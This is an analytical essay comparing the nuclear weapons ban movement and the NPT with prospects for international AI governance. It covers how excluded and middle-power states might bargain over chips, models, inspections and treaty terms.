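Ritchie and Egeland argue in *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (2018) that the ban movement tried to change which weapons people regard as legitimate because its members could not coerce a nuclear-armed state. In *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, Ritchie also argues that most accounts of the nuclear order neglect the power relations that hold it together. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2017 that most of the world's states were claiming the authority to say what counts as security.

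The movement needed money and organisation as well as a moral argument. Ritchie and Egeland trace it to lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked on the cluster munitions ban. Norway's government then paid for several years of research and helped ICAN, still a fairly small campaign, to open an office in Geneva. The organisers typically left out civil society groups that doubted the case for a ban. Norway, a NATO member and the campaign's main sponsor, later stayed away from the negotiations, but the campaign continued without its support.

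The ban treaty also came after decades of less successful efforts. Egeland's book *The Struggle for Abolition* follows these efforts from 1968 to 2021 (reviewed in Egel 2025, *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*). Excluded states may not have that long to influence AI.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Four things helped the ban's supporters: a forum that votes, a simple prohibition, members who gave up little, and an organised campaign.

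Excluded states can take AI to the General Assembly, as they did nuclear weapons, but the size of the majority there depends on who sponsors the resolution. About 160 states backed Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected.

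The Russian draft was modest. It affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The state news site Vesti reported that a Russian diplomat had told the news agency RIA Novosti the draft also stressed that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. Many excluded governments would agree. Yet its 79 votes were only 58% of those cast for or against, short of the two-thirds needed to adopt a treaty by vote at the conference that wrote the nuclear ban. A proposal from Austria or Brazil would probably do better than one from a great power.

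A simple prohibition is harder to devise for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, and the NPT could ban it while protecting civil nuclear energy. But the same AI model can translate a hospital's records and look for flaws in its software. Bans on particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, are easier to write. A ban on training very large models would need a numerical limit that someone would have to keep revising.

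A training ban would deprive excluded states of the benefits they expect from other countries' future models, even though almost none of them trains the most advanced models itself. By contrast, few governments without nuclear weapons thought they were missing a source of economic growth. When the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel in February 2026, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for rules that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries", the United Nations reported.

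Most excluded states therefore seem likely to demand access and a share of the benefits before they demand a ban. Leicht and Ball (2026) encourage this order of priorities in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers (countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China) can compete best at using advanced AI in their governments and economies.

This also makes a single campaign harder to organise. Groups that want to halt the most dangerous research and governments that want more computing power both object to American and Chinese dominance, but they disagree about what should replace it. On autonomous weapons, where campaigners do have a common demand, the Geneva talks have still produced no binding rules.

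### What excluded states could bargain with

In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company extended Mythos to partners in fifteen countries. The government also stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, but later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) concludes that countries should look for a point in the supply chain where the United States needs them.

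The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2026) lists many such points, from raw materials to talent. Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, suggests specific bargains, such as hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. The table compares the main assets.

| Asset | Who has it | What it might buy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and chips | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Continued access to the best models | The owners depend on American protection or technology |
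| Large markets | The EU, India, Brazil | Safety information, better terms | Closing the market also hurts local users |
| Land and energy for data centres | Malaysia, Brazil, the Gulf states | A guaranteed share of computing power | Other countries compete to host, and the chips need American licences |
| Minerals | Parts of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia | Investment | China refines many of them |
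| Data, including local languages | Most countries | Models that work better locally | Hard to withhold once public |
| UN votes | Every member | Legitimacy | Cannot force anyone to share technology |

The strongest of these assets is probably the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are used to make advanced chips and cannot yet be replaced. But Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their export control negotiations for *Challenges to Chokepoints* and found that ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage by itself. If so, a country with a few lithium mines is unlikely to gain much leverage from them.

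The countries with indispensable AI technology are mostly American allies, while the 118 states missing from the early AI initiatives have many votes but few chips. Nuclear politics had the same division, between states under the American nuclear umbrella and a non-aligned majority. A serious rival coalition for AI would probably need both groups, which the nuclear ban never had.

Even together, the excluded states would lack frontier models of their own and the means to check what others were doing. An agency that tracked chips would need sales records from the companies that design them, most of which are American. The IAEA had a similar problem in North Korea, where it relied on American satellite images to identify suspicious buildings. It could also take its own samples there, but no equally good test yet exists for what a data centre has trained.

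### Chinese open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American systems. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". A small gap weakens American threats to cut off other countries' access, because their hospitals and tax offices can use an alternative.

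If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect the world to divide into countries with and without access to the best models. Companies might keep rivals from training on their models' answers, or the best models might need more chips than anyone else could buy. Open models would still exist, but they would be a poor substitute in areas such as cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model.

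Open weights also change what excluded states can demand. A model that a country has downloaded is a more secure benefit than an account with a foreign company, because nobody can take it back. But the developer can decline to publish the next one. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China has offered developing countries more open-source cooperation while drafting export controls that could apply to models not yet released.

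For now, competition between the major powers gives smaller states some choice. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes overlapping and competing American, Chinese and European approaches to governing AI. A government that dislikes American terms can ask what China offers, but it would have less choice if the United States and China agreed on the terms.

### A hypothetical case: inspections with a military exemption

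In a hypothetical agreement, the United States and China require every large data centre in the world, except their own military ones, to accept inspectors who count the chips and look for prohibited training. Other states may join, and only members may buy advanced chips. The numbers below are also invented.

Supporters could defend the exemption in the same way as the one in the NPT. If the agreement is meant only to keep dangerous AI from spreading to new countries, the two leading powers have made no promise for inspectors to verify at their military sites. But if it is meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system, the exemption defeats that purpose, because an accident at a military data centre could harm everyone.

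The exemption might also be large. If the exempt sites held a million chips and a typical excluded country had 50,000, inspectors would have to visit twenty such countries to see as many chips as the exemption hid. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would avoid this problem by holding the United States and China to the same limits as everyone else.

Brazil could refuse the Additional Protocol without losing much because it had its own uranium industry. A country that refused AI inspections would keep its existing chips but could not replace them, and its data centres would be out of date within a few years. It could not turn to China, because China would be enforcing the same rule. It might face other penalties. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft by Scher and colleagues allows sanctions and asset restrictions against states that try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than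 people). If fifty countries that buy chips refused inspections together, they would probably achieve less than the Netherlands or Taiwan could by refusing to supply.

States can block a decision only in a body that needs their consent, and two governments can sign an agreement without going through such a body. The UN General Assembly could condemn an exemption for the United States and China, which might embarrass them but would not stop them. Excluded states would have the most leverage before they joined, if the founders wanted wide membership. West Germany and Italy won review conferences and a later decision on how long the NPT would last because the United States needed their signatures. States that buy AI could ask for an agreement that expired after five years unless most members renewed it.

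A regional group could require inspection of every data centre on its members' territory, civil or military, and ban the hosting of foreign military AI, much as Latin America bans the stationing of other countries' nuclear weapons. Members would lose some investment, and the United States might retaliate through chip licences. The effect would depend on how much military computing the two powers did abroad. They could move it home, but that would take time and electricity they might want for other things. The group could then ask both powers to sign a protocol promising not to use AI to attack members' power grids or banks. The Central Asian and Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zones suggest that a modest request would get more signatures.

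**Withdrawal.** A member that left would immediately lose access to new chips and perhaps to foreign models. A threat to leave would be stronger from a supplier than from a buyer, and a buyer's threat would be stronger before its economy came to depend on AI. Withdrawal could also release the member's neighbours from inspection, which would hurt a government worried about a rival's secret project. As with Iran and the NPT, a member may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving.

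Separate rules look like the best option for states with valuable data centre sites. Most other excluded states would find it easier to bargain over the terms of entry than to try any of the four responses after the agreement had started.

### Treaties led by middle powers

Some proposals start with modest cooperation among middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but together they can keep a real choice of technology. Before a summit between Canada and the EU in Montreal, Bello's *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (2026) urged both to demand information about powerful models that companies have not released. Canadian foreign policy experts proposed a "Middle Power Charter", and Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) called for AI governance to be at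 its centre.

Bello's request seems the most practical, because the EU has a market that companies want to keep and would not need to match American technology. But it would first help a small group of wealthy democracies. Excluded developing countries might end up reading a European summary of risks they had no part in assessing.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private companies, not states, are writing the rules for AI. A charter signed by governments might not cover the people making the decisions. But the American order of June 2026 showed that a government can still overrule the companies under its jurisdiction, so the objection applies more to Canada than to the United States.

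A much more ambitious plan would have middle powers stop anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions and then a full embargo, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions, though India has been moving closer to the United States.

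Unlike the nuclear ban, the plan gives middle powers a way to put pressure on the superpowers. Its main difficulty is timing, because a superpower that expected to win a decisive advantage within a few years might accept enormous economic losses to get it. The United States could also pressure members one at a time, as it pressured NATO allies in 2016, and much more would be at stake. A treaty that counts research as grounds for self-defence could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

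Forethought proposes a different protection, in which the United States would design its superintelligence to refuse orders to crush other countries. This resembles a negative security assurance built into software. Forethought admits that other governments would struggle to verify it, because they would need to know that Washington could not retrain or replace the system. It also warns that stronger middle powers could increase racing and the risk of war, and weaken control over biological weapons.

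### The case for an unequal regime

An unfair agreement can still work. Almost three-quarters of the states without nuclear weapons have brought an Additional Protocol into force, although the nuclear-weapon states accept much lighter versions. Many non-nuclear-weapon states also value the NPT because it restrains their neighbours. A small country might similarly prefer that only two governments have dangerous AI, rather than twenty.

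Unequal rules may also be quicker to agree. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. In a crisis, the United States and China might reach a deal in weeks that 193 governments would take years to negotiate. Insisting on equal rules could then mean having no inspections while the danger grew.

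This argument supports starting with an unequal agreement more strongly than it supports keeping it unequal. The Additional Protocol took 13 years to reach about 100 states, and the holdouts still include Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Iran, whose nuclear programmes matter more than most. AI changes too quickly for inspectors to wait that long. A few holdouts with large data centres could also matter more than a hundred members with none.

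### Sharing benefits early

Founders could instead include other states from the start and give them benefits they would not want to lose. They could let these states help choose inspectors, open all civil data centres to inspection on equal terms, and guarantee chips or model access to members that comply. Much of this would burden the leading powers far less than decades of disputes over each new inspection rule. In 1995 the NPT's sponsors had to offer a set of promises so that the treaty could be made permanent without a vote, and they still dispute one of those promises with Egypt.

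Sharing technology is also risky. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing access to an AI model over the internet is safer than sharing its weights, because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off an offender. But the supplier's ability to end access also makes a promise of access less valuable, as foreign users learned in June 2026. An agreement could require suppliers to give a year's notice before ending access for any reason except a proven violation.

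The evidence that including states early causes fewer problems later is suggestive at best, since nobody can rerun the NPT negotiations with better terms. Non-nuclear states took part in those negotiations, but the vague disarmament promise they won helped cause many of the later quarrels. An AI agreement that promised "fair access" without specifying how many chips, by what date and who would decide could easily lead to similar quarrels.
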